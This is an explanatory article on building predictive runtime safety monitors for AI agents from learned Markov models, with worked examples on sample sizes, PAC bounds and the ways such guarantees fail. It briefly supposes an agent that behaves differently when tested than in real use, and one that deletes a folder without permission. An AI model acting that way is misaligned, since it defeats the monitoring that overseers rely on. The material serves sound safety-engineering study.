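# Safety guarantees from learned models of an AI system's behavior

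## What is a runtime monitor, and why learn the model behind it?

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another system while it runs and raises an alarm when something has gone wrong or probably will. Engineers build monitors for aircraft, cars and robots, and lately for AI agents, which are programs where a language model picks each action and ordinary software carries it out. *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee, 2019) places monitoring between testing and model checking. Testing is easy but covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Model checking exhaustively searches a mathematical description of the system, but for many systems nobody can produce a complete description. A monitor checks only the run in progress.

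Suppose an agent tidies the files on an office computer. A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as "sorting", coarsely enough that a person could list all the states. A *trace* is the record of one run, the sequence of states or observations the system went through, such as "sorting, backed up, finished". A *safety property* states precisely what must never happen during a run, in this case that the agent never reaches the state "data lost".

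### Reporting a violation and predicting one

The simplest monitor compares the trace so far with the safety property and reports a violation once there is one. Until then, it can't determine whether the run will stay safe, because the next step may still violate the property. *Runtime Verification*, a set of university lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), therefore gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and a question mark. For a rule of the form "this never happens", a monitor with no knowledge of the system returns the question mark until the thing happens.

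A monitor that only detects broken rules often goes off too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a package from the porch. The agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that only checks this rule goes off at minute ten. A predictive monitor uses the state of the stove, the agent's location and the time elapsed to go off while the agent can still turn back. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee's motivating case is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a control system acting on a faulty sensor kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee argues that a monitor that followed the sequence of commands and estimated where it was heading might have disengaged the system and alerted the pilots in time.

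Unlike plain checking, prediction needs a model of what can come next. In a toy example from Bollig's notes, a system emits the letter p some number of times, then either one r or one e (for "error"), and then only p forever. The safety property is that no error ever occurs. During the opening p's, the verdict is the question mark. When an r arrives, the verdict immediately becomes "true", even though the run never ends, because the system's description rules out an error after an r. Without that description, a monitor could conclude nothing from the r.

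*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applies the same logic to a rover that inspects waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover's design model requires it to return to the entrance and abort the mission if it reads high radiation. After such a reading, every future the model allows ends in an abort, so the monitor can report that the mission will not be completed before the rover actually aborts it. This verdict holds only while the rover follows its model. If the rover drives on to another waypoint instead, the monitor returns a separate verdict, "rejected", because the assumptions behind the prediction no longer apply.

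Most systems could go on to either satisfy or violate the safety property, so a useful monitor has to estimate how likely a violation is. Its *risk estimate* is the estimated probability that the system will violate the property from the present point on, often within a fixed number of steps. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The safety property is that the plane keeps a minimum distance from the vehicles, the risk is the probability that it comes closer than that during the landing, and the plane aborts the landing if the risk is high enough.

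A classifier trained to map traces directly to "dangerous" or "not dangerous" can also produce such a number, without an explicit model or any states in between. Skurka and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same amount of data and found that monitors with a learned model reached a level of safety and accuracy that the classifiers did not. A classifier that predicts well has also learned some regularity in which events follow which, and it depends on its recordings as heavily as a learned model does.

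### Where the model comes from

For some systems, an engineer can write the model by hand. The documentation of PRISM, a program that computes probabilities of this kind, includes a model of a protocol that sends a file in chunks and resends a lost chunk a limited number of times. The modelers specified that the channel loses 2% of data messages and 1% of acknowledgments. With 16 chunks and two retries, the model has 677 states, and the probability that the sender does not report success is 0.000423. A reader can check this on paper. One attempt fails with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298, and all three attempts fail with probability 0.0298³, or about 0.0000265. The probability that this happens to at least one of the 16 chunks is about 16 times that, or 0.000423.

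An engine controller is more complicated, but the equations come from physics. In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues used a model with four operating modes (startup, normal, power and sensor failure) and differential equations for quantities such as the air-fuel ratio and the pressure in the intake manifold. They proved from the equations that, for selected patterns of driver behavior, the air-fuel ratio settles within 2% of its target after the throttle opens in normal mode, and stays there for a set period.

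In both cases a person chose the states or the equations and could give a reason for each. Nobody is in that position with a language-model agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep-learning models learn tasks from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions", and that training adjusts a network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, until the outputs improve. The developers therefore have an exact numerical description of the network, but it has no entry for a state such as "about to delete files without a backup".

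Reading such an entry out of the numbers is a research field of its own, and the work is slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Even on short, simple prompts, the company's method at the time captured only a fraction of the computation, and people needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent's run is far longer. It also depends on things outside the network, such as the files the agent finds and the replies it gets from users, and there is no hand-written model of those either.

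People can run the agent many times, record it, and estimate a model from the recordings. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) note that agents take tens to hundreds of steps per task, while the state structure behind their traces "is never written down". They start with a list of messages from the user, the agent and the tools it calls. They reduce each message to a short label such as "search", "edit" or "execute" and use the labels as states. Across twelve public collections of traces, this gave models with 7 to 43 states. The labels are coarse, and the models omit everything the labels leave out, so the fact that these models are much smaller than the file-transfer model doesn't show that agents are simpler than protocols.

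### The file-tidying agent in numbers

Suppose someone has recorded the file-tidying agent 100 times in the state "sorting". In 80 of the runs, it went on to "backed up" and then finished safely. In the other 20, it went to "deleting without backup", and 18 of those runs ended safely while 2 lost data.

These counts define a *Markov chain*, a model with states and fixed transition probabilities in which the next state depends only on the present one. The agent moves from "sorting" to "deleting without backup" with probability 20/100 = 0.2, and from there to "data lost" with probability 2/20 = 0.1. Wang and colleagues estimate the chain for their household agent in the same way. The state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" was followed by "stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded steps, which gives a probability of about 17%. Most of the more elaborate ways of learning a chain are also based on counting.

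The estimated risk is the product of the probabilities along the path to the bad state. It is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% while the agent is sorting, 10% once the agent is deleting without a backup, and zero after a backup.

The *threshold* is the level of risk at which the monitor raises the alarm. With a threshold of 5%, the monitor stays silent during sorting and goes off when the agent starts deleting without a backup, before any data is lost. On the recorded runs, it would have gone off 20 times. Eighteen of those are *false alarms*, alarms in runs that would have ended safely. There are no *missed alarms*, meaning violations without a warning. At a threshold of 1%, the monitor goes off in all 100 runs, 98 of them safe. At 15%, it never goes off, so it misses both losses.

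No threshold removes this trade-off, which can be severe in practice. Wang and colleagues tested their monitor in simulation on Apollo, a self-driving system. (They set the threshold on the probability of staying safe, which is converted to risk here.) With the alarm set to go off above a 70% risk, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in one collision scenario it gave only 0.34 seconds of warning before the crash. With the alarm set at 30%, it gave almost 24 seconds of warning in that scenario but also went off on every safe drive.

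So far the monitor has known which state the agent is in. Often it does not. A *hidden Markov model* is a Markov chain whose states the monitor cannot observe directly, only through noisy observations, as when a plane's camera gives an uncertain position for a vehicle on the runway. In the file example, suppose that the monitor cannot tell whether a backup exists and has only a log, in which a warning line appears in half of the runs that delete without a backup and in 5% of the runs that made one. Before the log line, the probability that the agent has left sorting without a backup is 20%. After a warning it is

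(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%.

The risk is then 0.71 × 0.1, or about 7%, so a monitor with a 5% threshold raises the alarm even though it has not observed the state.

### What a guarantee promises, and how it can fail

The 2% and the 10% are estimates from a sample, and another 100 recordings would give somewhat different figures. The usual way to state how far off they may be is a *PAC guarantee*, short for "probably approximately correct". Wang and colleagues define it for the probability that a run satisfies the safety property. Write p for that probability in the true system and p̂ for the same probability in the learned chain. The learned chain is PAC-correct if

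Pr( |p̂ − p| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the acceptable error in the estimate, and δ limits the chance that an unlucky set of recordings gives a larger error. Because risk is one minus the probability of staying safe, the same bound holds for the risk. If the true risk while sorting is 2%, then with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 there is at least a 95% chance that a round of recording yields an estimate between 1% and 3%. The choice of ε matters a good deal when risks are small. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.1, at which an estimated risk of 10% is compatible with a true risk anywhere from zero to 20%.

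A safety guarantee from a learned model can fail to protect people for three reasons: the model was learned from too few samples, the model has the wrong form, or the system behaves differently in use than it did when recorded. The following sections cover these reasons separately because their remedies have little in common.

The most familiar problem is having too few samples. The 10% figure for deleting without a backup comes from two losses in 20 runs. If the true rate of loss were 25%, 20 runs would still show two losses or fewer about one time in eleven, and the risk while sorting would then be 5%, already at the threshold. Real monitors have this problem too. Wang and colleagues learned each of their chains from 30 traces, which they say is well below what formal certification requires. More recordings reduce this error, and it is possible to calculate how many are enough.

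More recordings cannot fix a model that has the wrong form. Suppose that one deletion in five is from a shared folder, and that the agent loses data in half of those deletions and in none of the others. The chain has a single state for both kinds of deletion, so it assigns each a 10% risk. A million further runs would make the 10% more precise but bring it no closer to the true values of 50% and zero. This problem is called *misspecification*, and Wang and colleagues state that their PAC guarantee does not cover it.

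A model that was accurate for every recorded run can still become wrong if the agent's behavior changes. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee's method, like most, assumes that the recorded runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so its estimates apply to later runs only if those come from the same distribution. An agent that made a backup in 80 of 100 recorded runs might do so in only 50 of 100 on an office network where backups are slow. The risk while sorting would then be 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, but the monitor would still report 2%, and recording more runs under the old conditions would not reveal the difference. An engineer who thought of slow backups could record some runs on a slow network. It is harder to know what to record if the agent can tell a test from real use and acts differently in the two.

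## How is a monitor built from recorded behavior?

*Prevent* (2018) introduced the Prevent framework for building monitors for black-box systems, whose inner workings the engineer can't see. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee developed it in full a year later. The engineer turns raw traces into sequences of symbols, learns a model from them, and combines the model with the safety property. The engineer then computes the probability of a violation within a set number of steps and stores the results in a table. While the system runs, the monitor estimates the current state and looks up the risk, so nearly all the computation happens before the system goes into use.

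### From raw traces to symbols

A raw trace may be thousands of lines of text or a stream of operating-system calls, which is too detailed to use as a list of states. An *abstraction* is a rule that assigns the full situation of a system to one of a manageable number of states. A person wrote the rule for the file-tidying agent by choosing labels such as "sorting" and "backed up".

Prevent can derive part of the rule from the recordings. It counts how often a violation follows each symbol after a fixed number of steps, and it merges symbols whose counts don't differ significantly in a statistical test. With a gap of one step, only "deleting without backup" precedes "data lost", so "sorting", "backed up" and "finished" all become one symbol. The monitor then can't distinguish an agent about to start deleting from one that has finished. With a gap of two steps, "sorting" has a different count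 from the other two and stays separate. The method counts per trace rather than per visit to the symbol, so a common symbol with a small risk can get the same score as a rare symbol with a large risk.

### Learning a Markov chain by merging

If each symbol is a state, learning the chain only requires counting the transitions between symbols. But the same symbol can occur in situations with different futures, so the Alergia family of algorithms starts by treating every situation as a separate state, then merges those whose futures look similar.

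The first step is to build a *prefix tree*, which represents only the recorded behavior. Each distinct beginning of a trace has its own node, marked with the number of runs that began that way. For the 100 runs of the file-tidying agent, the first node is "sorting" (100), which branches into "backed up" (80) and "deleting without backup" (20). "Backed up" leads to "finished" (80), and "deleting without backup" leads to a second "finished" node (18) and to "data lost" (2).

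The algorithm works outward from the first node and compares each new node with the ones it has kept. If two nodes have the same label and no significant difference in what follows them, it merges them and adds up their counts. Otherwise, it keeps the new node as a separate state. Here, the two "finished" nodes merge. Finally, it divides the count of each transition by the total for its starting state to get the transition's probability.

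The usual test for a significant difference uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true one. Suppose the algorithm has seen two nodes n₁ and n₂ times, and a given symbol came next f₁ and f₂ times. It keeps the nodes apart if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where a smaller α demands stronger evidence of a difference.

Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee demonstrates the method on a program that simulates a die by flipping a coin. From 1,000 traces, the algorithm built a tree with 15 nodes below its root and merged them into 13 states, as many as the true model has. The learned probabilities for the coin flips were between 0.48 and 0.52, and the true value is 0.5. As the number of traces grows without limit, the learned chain converges to the true one if the system is a finite Markov chain in which the trace always determines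 the state.

With few traces, the test can hide a danger. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* that such algorithms treat two candidate states as identical unless the traces contain clear evidence against it. Suppose that the file-tidying agent also deletes files after making a backup, and that the log says "deleting" in both cases. None of the 80 runs with a backup lost data, and 2 of the 20 without one did. For samples of this size and α = 0.05, the test tolerates a difference of 0.46 between the loss rates, and the observed difference is only 0.10. The algorithm therefore merges the two nodes into one state with a risk of 2/100, so a monitor with a 5% threshold never goes off. At the same rates, the algorithm would need about 2,100 runs to keep the nodes apart.

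### Fitting a hidden Markov model

When the trace does not determine the state, Prevent fits a hidden Markov model instead. Its parameters are the probability of starting in each hidden state, the probability of moving from one to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. Because the recordings don't show the hidden states, the *Baum-Welch algorithm* estimates the transition counts.

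It starts from random parameters. Using these, it computes the probability γₜ(i) that the system was in hidden state i at step t, and the probability ξₜ(i, j) that it moved from i to j at that step. It then treats these probabilities as fractional counts and computes a new transition probability T(i, j):

T(i, j) = Σₜ ξₜ(i, j) / Σₜ γₜ(i).

It updates the other parameters in the same way, then repeats both steps until the recordings stop becoming more probable under the model.

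The result depends on the random start, because the algorithm may stop at parameters that no small change improves but that are far from the best ones. The engineer must also choose the number of hidden states. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee trained models of different sizes and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. For the die, the model with 11 hidden states scored best. On one short test trace, its typical error was 10 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.01), compared with 0.7 points (0.00005) for the merged chain. The hidden Markov model's training had stopped at a poor solution that did not fully separate situations with the same coin result but different futures.

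### Transitions that nobody recorded

Write N(i, j) for the number of times that state j followed state i, and N(i) for the number of recorded steps out of i. *Frequency estimation* sets the transition probability to

p̂(i, j) = N(i, j) / N(i).

A transition that never occurred in the recordings gets probability zero. The agent was never recorded losing data straight after a backup, so the monitor reports no risk there, whether the count is 0 out of 80 or 0 out of 80 million. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) explains that this makes a common measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, infinite if the sample misses a symbol with a nonzero true probability.

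*Laplace smoothing* adds a constant β, often 1, to every count. With k states in the model, the estimate becomes

p̂(i, j) = (N(i, j) + β) / (N(i) + kβ).

The file-tidying agent has five states, so with β = 1 the probability of losing data right after a backup is 1/85, or 1.2%. The probability of losing data right after a deletion without a backup rises from 10% to 3/25, or 12%. The probability of losing data within two steps of "sorting" rises from 2% to about 4.3%, and nearly half of that 4.3% comes from transitions that were never recorded.

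Whether that is an improvement depends on what one believed beforehand. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that adding β gives the best possible predictions if the transition probabilities were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter β. For β = 1, this means every set of probabilities for the next state was equally likely before anyone looked at the data. Few people would believe that about an agent that has just made a backup. The smoothed risk also depends on how finely the engineer divides the states, because each additional state receives its own β.

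Smoothing makes every transition possible in the model, even absurd ones, which is sometimes useful. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) uses smoothing to obtain a chain in which any state can be reached from any other. In a safety monitor, though, it seems better to smooth only the transitions that an engineer considers possible, or to give each probability a range instead of a single value. Prevent's merged chains use unsmoothed frequencies.

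### From the model to a table of risks

The learned model describes what the system may do next, and an *automaton* identifies which runs violate the safety property. The automaton is a small machine with a few states that reads the trace one symbol at a time and keeps track of whatever the property depends on. For "the agent never loses data", it needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "violated". The property "the agent never deletes twice in a row without a backup" needs a third state, for runs with one such deletion so far.

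The engineer then forms the *product* of the model and the automaton. Each state of the product is a pair, such as ("sorting", "one deletion so far"). The model supplies the transition probabilities, and the automaton changes state according to the symbol that occurs. Five model states and three automaton states give at most 15 pairs. A violation occurs when the product reaches any pair whose second part is "violated", so the same calculation works for every property of this kind.

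Let R(s, t) be the probability of reaching a violation from pair s within t steps. It is 1 if s is already a violation. For any other pair, R(s, 0) is 0 and

R(s, t) = Σ P(s, s′) × R(s′, t − 1),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all possible next pairs s′. For the file-tidying agent, the risk within one step is 0.1 in "deleting without backup" and zero in "sorting". Within two steps, the risk in "sorting" is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

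The limit on the number of steps, called the *prediction horizon* h, determines how early a warning can come. With h = 1, the monitor reports no risk during sorting. Removing the limit often makes the risk estimate useless, because a system that runs forever with a constant chance of failure at each step will eventually fail, so the risk is always 1. In Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee's die example, the learned chain puts the probability of rolling a six, from a point two flips away, at 0.26 within two flips, 0.33 within four and 0.35 within eight. The true values are about 0.25, 0.31 and 0.33.

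These sums involve large matrices and would be slow to compute on the small computers inside vehicles. Prevent computes them in advance and stores the risk for every pair and every number of steps up to h. A lookup at run time takes the same short time whatever the table's size, but memory use grows with the number of pairs and the horizon.

### Estimating the current state

For a merged chain, the monitor finds the current state by following the trace through the model. For a hidden Markov model, it has to estimate the state, and there are two common ways to do this.

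The monitor can keep a probability for every hidden state. Write b(s) for the present probability of state s. When a new observation y arrives, the monitor computes

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, y) × Σ b(s) T(s, s′),

where the sum runs over all states s, O(s′, y) is the probability of observing y in state s′, and the sign ∝ means that the monitor rescales the results to add up to 1. The risk estimate is the average of the stored risks, weighted by these probabilities.

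Alternatively, the monitor can run the *Viterbi algorithm*, which replaces the sum with a maximum to find the most likely path through the hidden states. The monitor then looks up the risk for the last state on that path.

A monitor that tracks the distribution over states can report a very different risk from one that tracks only the most likely state. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the monitor sees only a log, the warning line appears in 15% of the runs with a backup instead of 5%. After a warning, the probability that there is no backup is then 0.10/(0.10 + 0.12), or about 45%. The first monitor reports a risk of 4.5%, while the second calculates the risk as if a backup existed and reports zero. Dangerous states are usually less likely than safe ones, so this error tends to occur exactly when an alert from the monitor would be useful.

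Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee offers both options and recommends Viterbi for large models because it is faster. The thesis estimates that the computation needed for the full distribution grows with the cube of the number of hidden states, but this assumes the monitor reprocesses the whole trace each time. If the monitor instead updates the previous distribution with the formula above, the number of operations is roughly the square of the number of states, or a few hundred for a model with 20 states. For models this small, there is little reason to discard the distribution.

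An engineer can also build a monitor without a Markov model. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, ran driving simulations and labeled each run safe or unsafe using information available only in the simulator, such as exact distances. They then searched for a short logical formula over the car's own sensor readings that predicted the label some steps ahead. The formula is easy to read, and the engineer can penalize missed alarms more than false ones during the search. But it gives a verdict for the whole run so far, not a probability of violation for each state.

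### How well Prevent's monitors worked

Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee tested the framework on two simulated distributed systems and on recordings from a real drone. The first system was the *dining philosophers*, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. The monitor, trained on 100 traces, observed one philosopher and predicted whether that philosopher would eat within the horizon. For 3 to 10 philosophers, the hidden Markov models had 10 to 17 states and the lookup tables had 110 to 360 rows.

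On 100 test traces, the average error was between 0.8 and 1.75 steps, while the next meal was typically 3 to 10 steps away. However, the error measure is lenient. It multiplies the actual number of steps to the next meal by the monitor's probability that a meal will come, then counts how far the result falls below the actual number as the error. It also leaves out any part of a trace after the last meal, so a monitor that always reported a 100% chance of a meal would have no error.

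In the same study, the recording conditions changed the risk estimate for identical behavior. One model was built from recordings of the ordinary system, and another from recordings in which the neighbors held on to their first fork for longer. On the same trace, the second model predicted starvation with a higher probability, and Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee notes that it tends to give more false alarms.

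The drone was a hexacopter, a six-rotor helicopter. Its software communicates through messages, and the safety property was that no message error occurs. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee caused errors by adding a program that only used up processor time, and built a hidden Markov model with 19 states from one second of recordings with this program fully active. The monitor then ran on a different recording, in which the interference began in the middle of the flight.

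The monitor's highest risk estimate, 15%, came 46 steps before the error, so a 10% threshold would have given a useful warning. But the thesis covers only this one error and does not report how often such a threshold would raise false alarms. At some points the estimate dropped to zero because a sequence of three identical calls had never occurred in the training data, and the monitor could not match it to any state. The estimate also fell after its peak because Prevent counts the horizon down, predicting errors within 50 steps, then within 49, and so on before starting again. An operator could mistake this fall for a drop in risk. Using the full horizon at every step would avoid this.

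In the third system, Herman's algorithm, computers in a ring pass tokens around until exactly one token is left. The monitor predicted whether this would happen in the next step. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee knew the true model here, so he could measure the errors directly. The training data were 1,000 traces. The table compares a chain learned from the full traces with two models learned after symbols were merged automatically. The errors for those two models are root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

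| Computers in the ring | States in the true model | States in the chain from full traces | Error, chain after merging symbols | Error, hidden Markov model after merging symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 18 | 53 | 8 |
| 7 | 128 | 1,319 | 57 | 12 |
| 9 | 512 | 7,914 | 89 | 13 |
| 11 | 2,048 | ran out of memory | 94 | 12 |

With nine computers, learning from the full traces took about 37 hours and produced a chain with 15 times as many states as the true one. Merging the symbols cut training to minutes, but the resulting chain was nearly always wrong. The hidden Markov models had at most seven states and did far better, because hidden states can separate situations that share a symbol after merging. Still, an error of 12 points would be much larger than the risks of a few percent that matter for the file-tidying agent. Errors were smaller at longer horizons. With five computers and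 a horizon of five steps, the hidden Markov model was off by about 2 points and the chain by 9.

All three studies used failures or events that occur fairly often. The thesis extends the method to rare ones by sampling from an altered system.

### Learning from logs or from chosen queries

Prevent learns *passively*, using only the traces that the engineer supplies. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]*, stress that such a model contains only behavior that appears in the traces, and that running the system on random inputs does not guarantee that all relevant behavior will appear. They therefore check the learned model against the system's source code, using a program that searches for missing transitions and turns each one into a new trace. This works for ordinary control software, but a language model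 has no source code of this kind to search.

*Active* learning chooses inputs, runs the system on them, and uses the results to decide what to try next, all without needing the code. *Black-box checking* combines this with a search for violations. It learns a model, searches the model for an input that would violate the safety property, and tries that input on the real system. This either confirms the violation or shows that the model was wrong, in which case the result becomes new training data. When the model contains no violation, black-box checking uses random tests to look for other differences between the model and the system.

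That procedure assumes that the same input always leads to the same output. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) extended active learning to systems with random behavior. Its algorithm learns a *Markov decision process*, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities also depend on an input chosen at each step. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) combines active learning with Baum-Welch to learn the same kind of model.

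Shijubo and colleagues built *probabilistic black-box checking* on this. Their program learns a Markov decision process and computes the strategy for choosing inputs that makes a given event most likely. It then runs the real system thousands of times with those inputs. If the observed frequency differs significantly from the model's prediction, the program looks for a trace that explains the difference and relearns the model.

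An earlier method learns passively from batches of traces. It also reruns the system, but mostly repeats the inputs that have worked best so far. On average, the active method came close to the true maximum probability in all 24 test problems, which included communication protocols and robots on a grid. The earlier method fell more than 2.5% short in 11 of them. On the larger robot grid, the best possible chance of reaching the goal was 67%. The active method averaged 67% and the earlier method 7%, with some of the earlier method's runs never finding a way to the goal. On the communication protocols, where the event was a crash, the two methods did about equally well.

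For an AI system, the event would be a violation, and finding the inputs that make it most likely is useful in itself. But the method has two demanding requirements. Operators must be able to reset the system to its starting state, and the outputs must contain enough information to identify the model's current state. Resetting is possible for an agent that works on a copy of a file system with a simulated user, but not for one that sends email to real customers. Coarse labels for an agent's actions will often contain too little information to identify the state.

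The method also needs many runs. Shijubo and colleagues used between 1.2 million and 15 million steps on systems with 35 to 471 states. For an agent that takes 50 steps per task, that is 24,000 to 300,000 tasks. A large company could run that many, but a small one might not be able to.

Operators who can rerun their system should still choose at least some of the runs actively. Only 20 of the 100 recordings of the file-tidying agent reached "deleting without backup", and the risk estimate depends mostly on what happened in those 20. An operator who can save and restore the agent's situation could restart it from that point 1,000 times and get a much better estimate than the current 2 in 20. The probability that the agent reaches that point in ordinary use has to come from ordinary logs, because the learner picks informative inputs regardless of how often users ask for them.

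## How many recorded runs does a guarantee need?

For a single probability, the answer depends on how precise and how certain the estimate has to be, and not on how complicated the system is. Take the probability that a run of the file-tidying agent loses data. Write p for the true probability and p̂ for the fraction of n independent runs that lost data. The *Okamoto bound*, also called the Chernoff bound, guarantees that p̂ is within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ if

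n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 3.689/0.02 = 184.4, so 185 runs are enough for any system and any safety property that a run either satisfies or violates. Lowering δ to 0.001 for more certainty raises the number only to 381, but halving ε for more precision quadruples it. An estimate that may be off by 10 points is of little use for a monitor with a 5% threshold, and ε = 0.01 takes 18,445 runs with δ = 0.05. The 30 traces that Wang and colleagues used for each of their chains correspond to an ε of about 0.25 at the same δ.

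### Tighter bounds for one probability

The Okamoto bound has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where the fraction varies most from sample to sample. Safety engineers mostly deal with probabilities near zero, where it varies much less. Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, therefore use a stopping rule due to Chen, which takes the estimate itself into account. Testers keep recording until

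n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) × [¼ − (|½ − p̂| − ⅔ε)²].

The bracketed term is never larger than ¼, and at ¼ the formula reduces to the Okamoto bound, so the rule never requires more than 185 runs at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If about 2% of the runs lose data, sampling stops after about 60 runs. At ε = 0.01 and the same loss rate, the reduction is larger, from 18,445 runs to about 1,900.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods for estimating such probabilities. It finds that the guarantee of Chen's rule appears to hold in practice, but nobody has proved it for probabilities near ½. For other probabilities, there is a proof only for errors in one direction. Testers who want a proven guarantee can fix the number of runs in advance and compute a *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which Budde and colleagues recommend.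 This interval contains every value of p under which the observed number of losses would not be too surprising. Its upper end is the p at which that many losses or fewer would occur with probability δ/2, and its lower end is the p at which that many or more would occur with probability δ/2.

For the 2 losses in 100 runs of the file-tidying agent, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is sound, goes from 0.2% to 7% at 95% confidence. The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), ends at 4.7%. With a 5% threshold, only the textbook interval would support the claim that the agent is safe to leave alone while sorting. According to Budde and colleagues, many programs for this kind of analysis still use the same approximation as the textbook formula, and so give wrong answers more often than their stated error rate. For the 2 losses in 20 deletions without a backup, the Clopper-Pearson interval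 goes from 1.2% to 32%.

### Learning a whole chain for one property

*Statistical model checking* means running a system many times and counting how often a property holds. Bazille and colleagues prove that, for one common kind of property, learning a Markov chain needs no more data than a single count does, even though the chain contains many transition probabilities.

Their property is *time to failure*, which means that the system, starting from an initial state, reaches a failure state before it returns to the initial state. Each trace ends at whichever comes first. The learner uses plain frequency estimation. The theorem states that the probability of failure in the learned chain then exactly equals the fraction of recorded traces that ended in failure. Any bound on the error of that fraction is therefore also a bound on the error of the chain's failure probability.

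For the file-tidying agent this is obvious, since 20/100 × 2/20 = 2/100. It is less obvious when a trace can visit a state several times. Suppose that an agent leaves its starting state and enters "retrying". In 75 of 100 recorded runs, it retries once and returns to the start. In the other 25, it retries twice and then fails. The recordings contain 125 steps out of "retrying": 75 to the start, 25 back to "retrying" and 25 to failure. The learned probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The probability r of failing from "retrying" satisfies

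r = 0.2 + 0.2 × r,

so r = 0.25, the recorded share of failures. The general proof replaces the recorded traces with an equivalent set that has the same transition frequencies, but in which what follows a state no longer depends on what came before it.

This guarantee covers only the failure probability from the starting state. A monitor uses the chain's risk estimate at every state the system passes through, and the theorem gives no bound for these estimates. In the example, every recorded run that retried a second time went on to fail, but the chain gives a risk of 25% at both the first and second retry. More runs would not fix this, because the chain is misspecified.

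Even when the states are right, the number of runs can be misleading, because often few of them reach the state where the alarm matters most. Of 185 runs of the file-tidying agent, about 37 will pass through "deleting without backup". For 37 visits, the Okamoto bound gives an ε of 0.22, so a risk estimated at 10% in that state might be anywhere between zero and 32%. To bring ε down to 0.1 there, the testers need 185 visits to that state, or about 925 ordinary runs. If the agent deleted without a backup in only one run in a thousand, they would need 185,000 runs.

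### Guarantees for every property at once

A company may also want to learn one model and decide later which safety properties to check. This is possible only for some properties.

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, describes what happens along a single run, which may be infinite. Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method can use a finite set of traces to produce a chain that is accurate for every LTL formula, unless the learned chain matches the true one exactly. Suppose an agent handles one job after another and skips the backup in 20% of them, but the rate in the learned chain is 20.1%. The property "in the first 10 million jobs, the agent skips the backup more than 20.05% of the time" then almost always holds in the learned chain and almost never in the true system. LTL can express this property, though the formula would be extremely long, and for any smaller error there is a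 longer formula that reveals it.

Nobody would want a monitor for this property. The theorem rules out a promise that a learned model is accurate "for any specification", but not a guarantee for a safety property chosen in advance.

*Computation tree logic*, or CTL, describes which futures are possible from each state. The probability of any CTL property that Bazille and colleagues consider reduces to the probability that the system reaches one set of states while passing only through another. A chain with finitely many states has only finitely many such pairs of sets, so even formulas that count to 10 million add no new pairs. Most safety properties for monitors have this form. A guarantee is possible for CTL, and the number of recorded runs it needs depends on the structure of the chain.

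### How small errors grow

Bazille and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system of three states. Suppose an agent is waiting for permission to delete a folder. At each step, it deletes the folder without permission with probability τ, gives up with probability τ, and otherwise keeps waiting. The first two outcomes are final and equally likely, so the agent eventually deletes the folder with probability 0.5, however small τ is.

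Let τ be 0.001, and suppose that the testers have recorded 4,000 steps of waiting. On average, four of those steps would lead to deletion and four to giving up. The testers happen to see two and six. The learned probabilities are

2/4,000 = 0.0005 and 6/4,000 = 0.0015.

Each is wrong by only 0.0005. But the learned probability of eventually deleting the folder is

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0015) = 0.25

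instead of 0.50. In general, if η is the sum of the errors in the two probabilities (here 0.001), the learned value is ½ − η/(4τ). Nor were the testers especially unlucky. When eight such runs end, the split is at least as uneven as two to six 29% of the time.

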